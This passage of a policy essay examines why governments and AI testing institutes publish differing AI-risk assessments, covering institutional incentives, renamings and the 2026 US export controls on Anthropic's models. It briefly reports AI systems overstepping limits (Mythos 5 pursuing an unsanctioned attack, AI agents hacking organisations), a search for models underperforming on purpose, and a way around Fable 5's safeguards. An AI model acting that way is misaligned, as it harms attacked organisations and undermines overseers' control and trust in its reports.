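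How much shared evidence narrows disagreement depends on the risk. Sharing code and test settings removed about three-quarters of the gap between the institutes' mathematics scores for Llama. Sharing intelligence could narrow disagreement about cyberattacks nearly as much. In the earlier example, two bodies' estimates differed about tenfold because they differed by a factor of 1.6 at each of five steps. If the bodies pooled what they knew about attackers, they might agree on intent, access and competence. They would then differ only on defences and scale, and the gap would fall to about 2.6 times (1.6²). The numbers in this example are invented, but agencies do collect information on attackers' intent, access and competence.

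Disagreements about biological weapons are harder to resolve by sharing evidence, because much of the missing evidence doesn't exist yet. If governments and institutes pooled their secrets, they might establish whether particular groups are trying to make such a weapon. They still wouldn't learn how much current models help novices in a laboratory. Measuring that would take larger trials than anyone has run.

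Shared information would probably do least to reduce disagreement about permanent loss of control. The forecasting study's 5% is a rough guide to how much one good near-term question could reduce it, and several questions together might reduce it more. The British and American governments had access to mostly the same models until September 2026, and their institutes worked together, but their public positions on the risk still differed. American officials may have classified evidence that justifies their milder language, and outsiders can't rule that out as long as those officials test the leading models in secret.

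## Institutional incentives and strategic signalling

Two officials with the same evidence may publish different conclusions about AI because their organisations reward different beliefs, or because they choose their words to influence different audiences. Suppose a ministry's analyst would put the chance of a serious AI incident at 30% if no career or budget depended on the answer. If years of working on growth policy have lowered that estimate to 10%, the analyst will write 10% in a confidential memo too. If the analyst still believes 30% but publishes 10% to avoid frightening investors, the analyst will write 30% in the memo. A leaked memo could therefore expose strategic signalling, but it wouldn't show whether incentives had changed what the analyst believes.

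### Dependence on the companies

UK AISI tests new models only if their developers agree, so it has a reason not to upset them. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that a committee of MPs found in 2024 that the institute couldn't get some developers' models before release. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's researchers don't learn how companies train their best models. The researchers also keep much of their own research private, sharing it only with certain agencies and companies.

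There are also personal ties between public bodies and AI companies. Ian Hogarth, the investor who chairs the institute, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, took a lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026 while chairing ARIA, a public research funder. The chair of the House of Commons science committee called this "a clear conflict of interest". Clifford's case concerns ARIA rather than the institute, but it shows that the people with ties to both government and AI companies form a small group.

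The AI Security Institute's publications are the best evidence against the suspicion. Its staff have found and reported major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested. American officials restored its early access to new models around 11 October 2026, after a 17-day interruption, and on 23 October it published a post on why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned attack. An institute afraid of losing access again would probably have waited longer.

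Companies often benefit when the institute criticises their safeguards. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, told The New York Times that developers use the findings to strengthen their systems. A developer would find it much harder to accept advice not to release a model, and the institute has no power to block a release. Dependence on developers could therefore affect which questions the institute asks more than how it answers them, and outsiders can't easily check whether it does.

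The government could reduce the dependence by law. In October 2025, a peer asked whether the institute would get binding powers. The minister, Lloyd, replied in *AI Security Institute* (2025) that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. A drawback of binding powers is that companies that now show the institute more than they have to might show a regulator only what the law required.

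### A tester in a department that promotes AI

UK AISI belonged to DSIT, which also promoted the AI industry, until Prime Minister Burnham abolished the department in July 2026. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) reports that Gavin Freeguard, one of the department's critics, thought it had been too much in thrall to American technology companies and AI hype.

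The institute's new department has a similar mix of aims. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the institute moved to the Cabinet Office together with responsibility for AI strategy and public-sector AI adoption. A new AI Taskforce at the centre of government is supposed to realise AI's opportunities for growth. Until the end of September, Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. In the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), the AI minister thanked her for building up the institute and for establishing AI Growth Zones.

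Such a government has a reason to play danger down, but the evidence that it does so is mixed. In the press release for the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, officials stressed that no model had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour in the institute's tests, which fits that suspicion. But in an open letter in April 2026, Kendall and Jarvis warned business leaders that AI models were becoming able to do hacking work that had previously required rare expertise. Kendall was running DSIT at the time, and a minister whose main aim was to keep investors calm would have sent that warning privately, if at all.

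Britain also has economic reasons to take AI risks seriously. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, write that an industry for checking AI systems has grown up around the institute and employs more than 12,500 people. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report a government estimate that the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. Cavanaugh and Singer also regard early access to models as a source of security, growth and diplomatic leverage. The most advanced developers are mostly American and Chinese, so Britain might gain more from checking models than from selling them.

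A British government that wants growth could therefore gain by either exaggerating or minimising the danger. Its desire for growth is a poor explanation of any particular statement, because it would explain the opposite statement equally well.

The move to the Cabinet Office, which publishes the National Risk Register, came in the same summer as the hacking incidents, which changed the evidence. If loss of control appears in the register's next edition, it will therefore be hard to tell whether the reorganisation was the cause. Had the evidence and the scoring rules both stayed the same, the reorganisation would have been a likely cause, and the move might have provided a better test.

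### Money, staff and blame

An institute might stress danger to get a bigger budget, but UK AISI's planned funding fell after it had spent two years finding weaknesses in every model it tested. In its research plans of October 2025, DSIT (2025) gave the institute £66 million for that financial year and £60 million for each of the next four, a 9% cut followed by a freeze. DSIT described this funding as enough to maintain current operations. The recent Budget added money for AI testing and other things, but only after AI agents had hacked real organisations.

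Comparisons with the American centre can exaggerate how well funded the British institute is. The New York Times compares £360 million of British government money with about $10 million for the American centre this year, which implies a ratio of 48 to one. The British figure must cover several years, since the British institute's annual budget is about eight times the American centre's.

Recruitment probably affects the institute's views more than its budget does. Staff below senior leadership can earn at most £145,000 a year, and many turned down packages worth millions at AI companies. People who accept such a pay cut are more likely than other experts to think that AI is dangerous. This is a selection effect rather than an incentive, since staff gain nothing by being alarmed. Some staff may hope to return to the industry, which would give them a reason to stay on good terms with it.

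The institute has nevertheless published results that make AI look less dangerous. It commissioned the RAND trial in which AI gave novice hackers mostly insignificant help, and it reported finding no model that openly planned to underperform when it searched old test records. It also disclosed the August incident in its own tests, which made AI look more dangerous but also made the institute look careless.

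Blame may matter more than money. Let *p* be the chance that a danger is real, *F* the cost to an official of a false alarm, and *M* the cost of a missed warning. Warning has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and staying silent has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. An official who thinks only about blame will therefore warn if

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If failing to warn about a real danger would hurt a tester nine times as much as raising a false alarm, the tester will warn whenever they think the probability of danger is above 10%. If either mistake would do equal harm to a minister who is courting investors, the minister will warn only above 50%. When both put the probability at 30%, only the tester will warn.

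Past mistakes can shift that threshold. Lord Butler's 2004 review of British intelligence on Iraq's weapons found that some assessments reflected an over-reaction to earlier errors, which made worst-case estimates more likely to prevail. AI testers could face the same pressure after a year in which models repeatedly exceeded the published trends.

Officials can also protect themselves by making statements that no event could prove wrong. The institute's directors told Burnham that they were "highly uncertain" and that AI "could" outpace oversight. Both statements would be hard to hold against them whatever happens. But directors who were honestly uncertain would say the same, so the wording isn't evidence of self-protection.

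### What the renamings were meant to achieve

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the British institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, he said in a statement to Parliament that the name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on", and that its work didn't centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias (Kyle, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). Hogarth also said the focus had been on security from the start (quoted by Sims in Security Matters magazine).

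If the work wasn't changing, the new name must have been meant for an audience. The public was one, since Kyle wrote to the science committee that the change matched what people expected of such a body. Security agencies were probably another, since he also announced closer work with the Ministry of Defence's scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre. AI companies may have been a third, since he announced a partnership with Anthropic at the same time, according to Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic*.

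Journalists suspected that the renaming was also aimed at a fourth audience, the Trump administration. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* described it as part of a more business-friendly approach that brought Britain closer to American policy. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* predicted that the institute would stop working on bias and free speech and concentrate on cybersecurity and crime.

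The institute's later work fits Kyle's account better than the idea of a retreat from safety. The clearest addition was a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office. Lloyd's list of research topics from October 2025 includes autonomous systems as well as crime and cyber, chemical and biological risks. Narayan gave Parliament a similar list in March 2026. The institute also published a study in 2025 showing that chatbots can change people's political opinions, a topic that goes beyond a narrow focus on security. The language about growth was not new either, as DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* had already opened in 2023 by describing AI's potential for growth and productivity.

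Published topics are an incomplete measure, because the institute keeps much of its research private. They also can't show which projects the staff would have started under the old name.

Critics worried instead that "security" would lower the standard of proof. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, Khlaaf warned of superficial scrutiny that would give AI systems "a clean chit before they are ready". Her main concern was military uses, where mistakes can kill people and outsiders see the least of the testing. She argued that such systems need independent, safety-critical evaluation, insulated from industry partnerships.

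Defenders of the new name thought it would get more of the government to listen. The cybersecurity journalist Raywood called it a chance to "join up departments". Cooperation with the cyber agency has since become close, as in the Zero Energy test. This supports the defenders but doesn't answer Khlaaf's objection, because officials can take notice of a test even if it is too easy to pass.

The American renaming of June 2025 was more openly political. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and that the new centre would help American companies to innovate. The centre's publications also changed more than the British institute's, shifting towards reports on Chinese models. Lutnick's priorities may explain that shift, but so may the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025, which would have interested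 an American testing body whatever it was called. The change to "super intelligence" in 2026 followed an order to the whole federal government, so it is not evidence of the centre's own intentions.

### How to recognise a signal

In *Fixing the Facts* (2011), a study of the politicisation of intelligence, the political scientist Joshua Rovner argues that leaders are most tempted to bend intelligence when they have publicly committed to a policy that faces strong opposition at home. Secret information is useful to them because the public can't check it.

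Lord Butler's review team compared the British government's 2002 dossier on Iraq's weapons with the confidential assessments behind it. They found no deliberate distortion, but the dossier had not made the warnings about the limits of the intelligence clear enough. Readers of AI assessments rarely have both the public and confidential versions, so they need other tests as well.

| Test | What would suggest signalling | What else could explain it |
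|---|---|---|
| Do private and public versions differ? | The conclusions differ, not only the details | Officials removed secrets, and some caveats went with them |
| Does the wording follow diplomatic events? | It changes before a summit and changes back afterwards | New evidence arrived, or the summit served as a deadline |
| Does the government accept costs that match its words? | It warns of a danger but won't pay to reduce it | It doubts that the available remedies work |

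The most practical test is usually whether a government has backed its statements with laws and spending, because outsiders can see both. This can show that a government means what it says, but not the reasons for its position.

### The Paris refusals

About 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI at the Paris summit in February 2025. Britain and the United States refused for different reasons. The British government said the text lacked "practical clarity" and didn't deal sufficiently with national security, while Vice President JD Vance had warned the summit against excessive regulation.

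Many observers doubted the British explanation. Mark Say, in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, connected the renaming to the joint refusal and other signs that the government was paying less attention to AI safety. The timing somewhat supports this link, since Kyle announced the new name three days after the summit, at the Munich conference, where Vance was also speaking. But that conference takes place every February, and a minister with security news would want to announce it there anyway.

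Refusing to sign had few consequences for either government, because the declaration wasn't binding, so their later conduct is better evidence of whether they were sincere. The Trump administration has continued to keep its distance from international work on AI safety, for example by not backing the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which suggests that its refusal in Paris was probably sincere.

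If the British government wanted more clarity, it could have written some into its own law. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models, and in March 2025 the minister Feryal Clark repeated that the government intended to legislate. Two years after the manifesto, oliritchie was still asking for the promised rules in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. The delay makes the government's stated wish for clarity less convincing, but a government can honestly dislike a vague text and still be slow with its own bill. Without the private advice ministers received, it isn't possible to say how much they wanted to please Washington.

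### The export controls on Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen staff, so the company switched both models off for everyone. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), an Associated Press report, called the ban the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to advanced AI. It came ten days after President Trump's order making government vetting of new models voluntary.

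The government's reasons for imposing the controls are not well established. Its letter gave no details of the security concern, Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. According to Anthropic, officials said separately that they had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which were meant to keep users from accessing Mythos's hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the technique worked in only one specific case and could bring out similar abilities in other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

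Two days later, a senior official blamed Anthropic's reaction to the government's concerns, according to Lawrence (2026) in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. This change in emphasis doesn't prove signalling, because the government could have worried about both the flaw and the reaction. The account of what officials said in private also comes from Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares and had good reason to call the flaw minor.

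There are at least three plausible readings of the government's motive.

| Reading | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Officials feared the security flaw | They mentioned it to Anthropic, and lifted the controls after a review | GPT-5.5 stayed on sale, though Anthropic said it had the same weakness |
| Officials wanted to punish Anthropic | The two sides had been fighting over military contracts since February | OpenAI soon had to accept restrictions too, and the controls ended after 18 days |
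| Officials took Anthropic's own warnings literally | The company had called Mythos too dangerous for wide release | Fable 5 had gone on general release only days earlier |

The dispute began when Anthropic tried to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Trump told federal agencies to stop using the models, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the June directive was an attack on Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery". He also found it absurd that a government in favour of selling advanced chips to China would stop the British from using American models. The security researcher Peter Girnus instead blamed Anthropic, arguing that a government will eventually agree with a firm that keeps describing its product as a weapon.

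The ban cut off American customers from the models along with foreign ones, and it undercut the administration's own policy of getting allies to build on American AI. In Britain's House of Lords, a peer complained that Anthropic had been given less than 90 minutes to comply. The directive was therefore more than rhetoric, but officials may accept this kind of damage out of hostility as well as fear.

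OpenAI's case is more useful for telling the readings apart. *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to let the administration screen the users of its new model, which makes a pure grudge against Anthropic less likely. The controls on Anthropic ended on 30 June, according to *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (Xinhua, 2026). *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) adds that Anthropic had worked with the government before the controls were lifted. A real security concern probably played some part, but the public record can't show whether officials would have treated a company they liked the same way.

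### China's support for global rules

China signed the Paris declaration and supports international governance of AI, while its companies develop and release powerful models as fast as they can. The two policies are compatible because a country behind the leader has good reasons to want common rules and to keep catching up, whether or not its government is worried about the technology.

In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation at Shanghai's annual AI conference, three days after the White House published its AI Action Plan. The organisers had set the conference date in advance, so the timing doesn't show that the proposal was a reply to Washington, though Li may have sharpened his speech in response to the plan.

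Outsiders can't compare the Chinese leadership's private assessments of AI risks with its public ones. They can, at best, compare what officials tell foreigners with what they tell their own planners. China's national emergency plan covers AI security incidents, and President Xi called for early warning systems at a Politburo study session. This is evidence that Chinese leaders didn't invent their concern about AI risks to impress foreign diplomats, although state media reported Xi's remarks and he would have expected foreigners to read them.

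Chinese policy imposes different costs on developers depending on the risk. Developers bear real costs to comply with binding rules on political content. For loss of control, the government has mostly issued guidance, which companies can follow without delaying a release. Chinese officials may worry less about that risk than their speeches suggest, or they may think that slowing development unilaterally would only help the United States. American officials make the same argument about China.

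### Britain before its G20 presidency

Burnham gave his warnings on 30 November 2026, just before a year in which Britain will lead the G20 and he will need a subject for its summit. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can use the presidency to lead on global guardrails, but only if the United States and China take part. A prime minister in that position gains by making the danger sound urgent. He also gains by having the institute's findings to offer, because few other governments have anything similar.

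Burnham does fairly well on the first test, since he published his testers' advice within a day of its date. But de Zoete and Burnikell dated their letter the day before he was due to appear before MPs, so they may have written it with publication in mind, in which case it can't serve as a private version. Burnham's own wording also varied. According to Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, he told the MPs that AI "could tip into a technology that creates significant harm". His press release was blunter about the tipping point, which looks more like ordinary press work than a plan to mislead.

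The timing of the hearing is weak evidence of Burnham's motives because it has too many possible explanations. The hearing followed a summer of incidents, the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions four days earlier, and his conversations with the heads of two AI companies. The Straits Times reports that he found it "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown as an issue since he took office in July. He also said that the world couldn't wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027, which he would have had less reason to say if he only wanted a success at the summit.

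The costs so far are modest. In June, a minister told the House of Lords that the government was investing £1.6 billion in Britain's own AI capabilities, while the October 2025 plans gave UK AISI £240 million over four years. The gap doesn't prove that ministers care less about safety, because building AI costs far more than testing it. The recent Budget has also narrowed the gap. Ministers have accepted some political risk as well. Two days after the hearing, Narayan advised people to open a second bank account in case of cyberattacks, which a government that wants to reassure investors would be reluctant to do.

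Legislation will be a better test of ministers' warnings. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that the government plans new laws as well as cybersecurity reviews, and ITPro's *Reports* says Narayan has said he would consider compulsory testing before release if needed. A law that gave UK AISI a right to see new models would risk the goodwill of the companies and perhaps of Washington, which the institute still needs. If ministers passed it anyway, their warnings would be much harder to dismiss as preparation for a summit.
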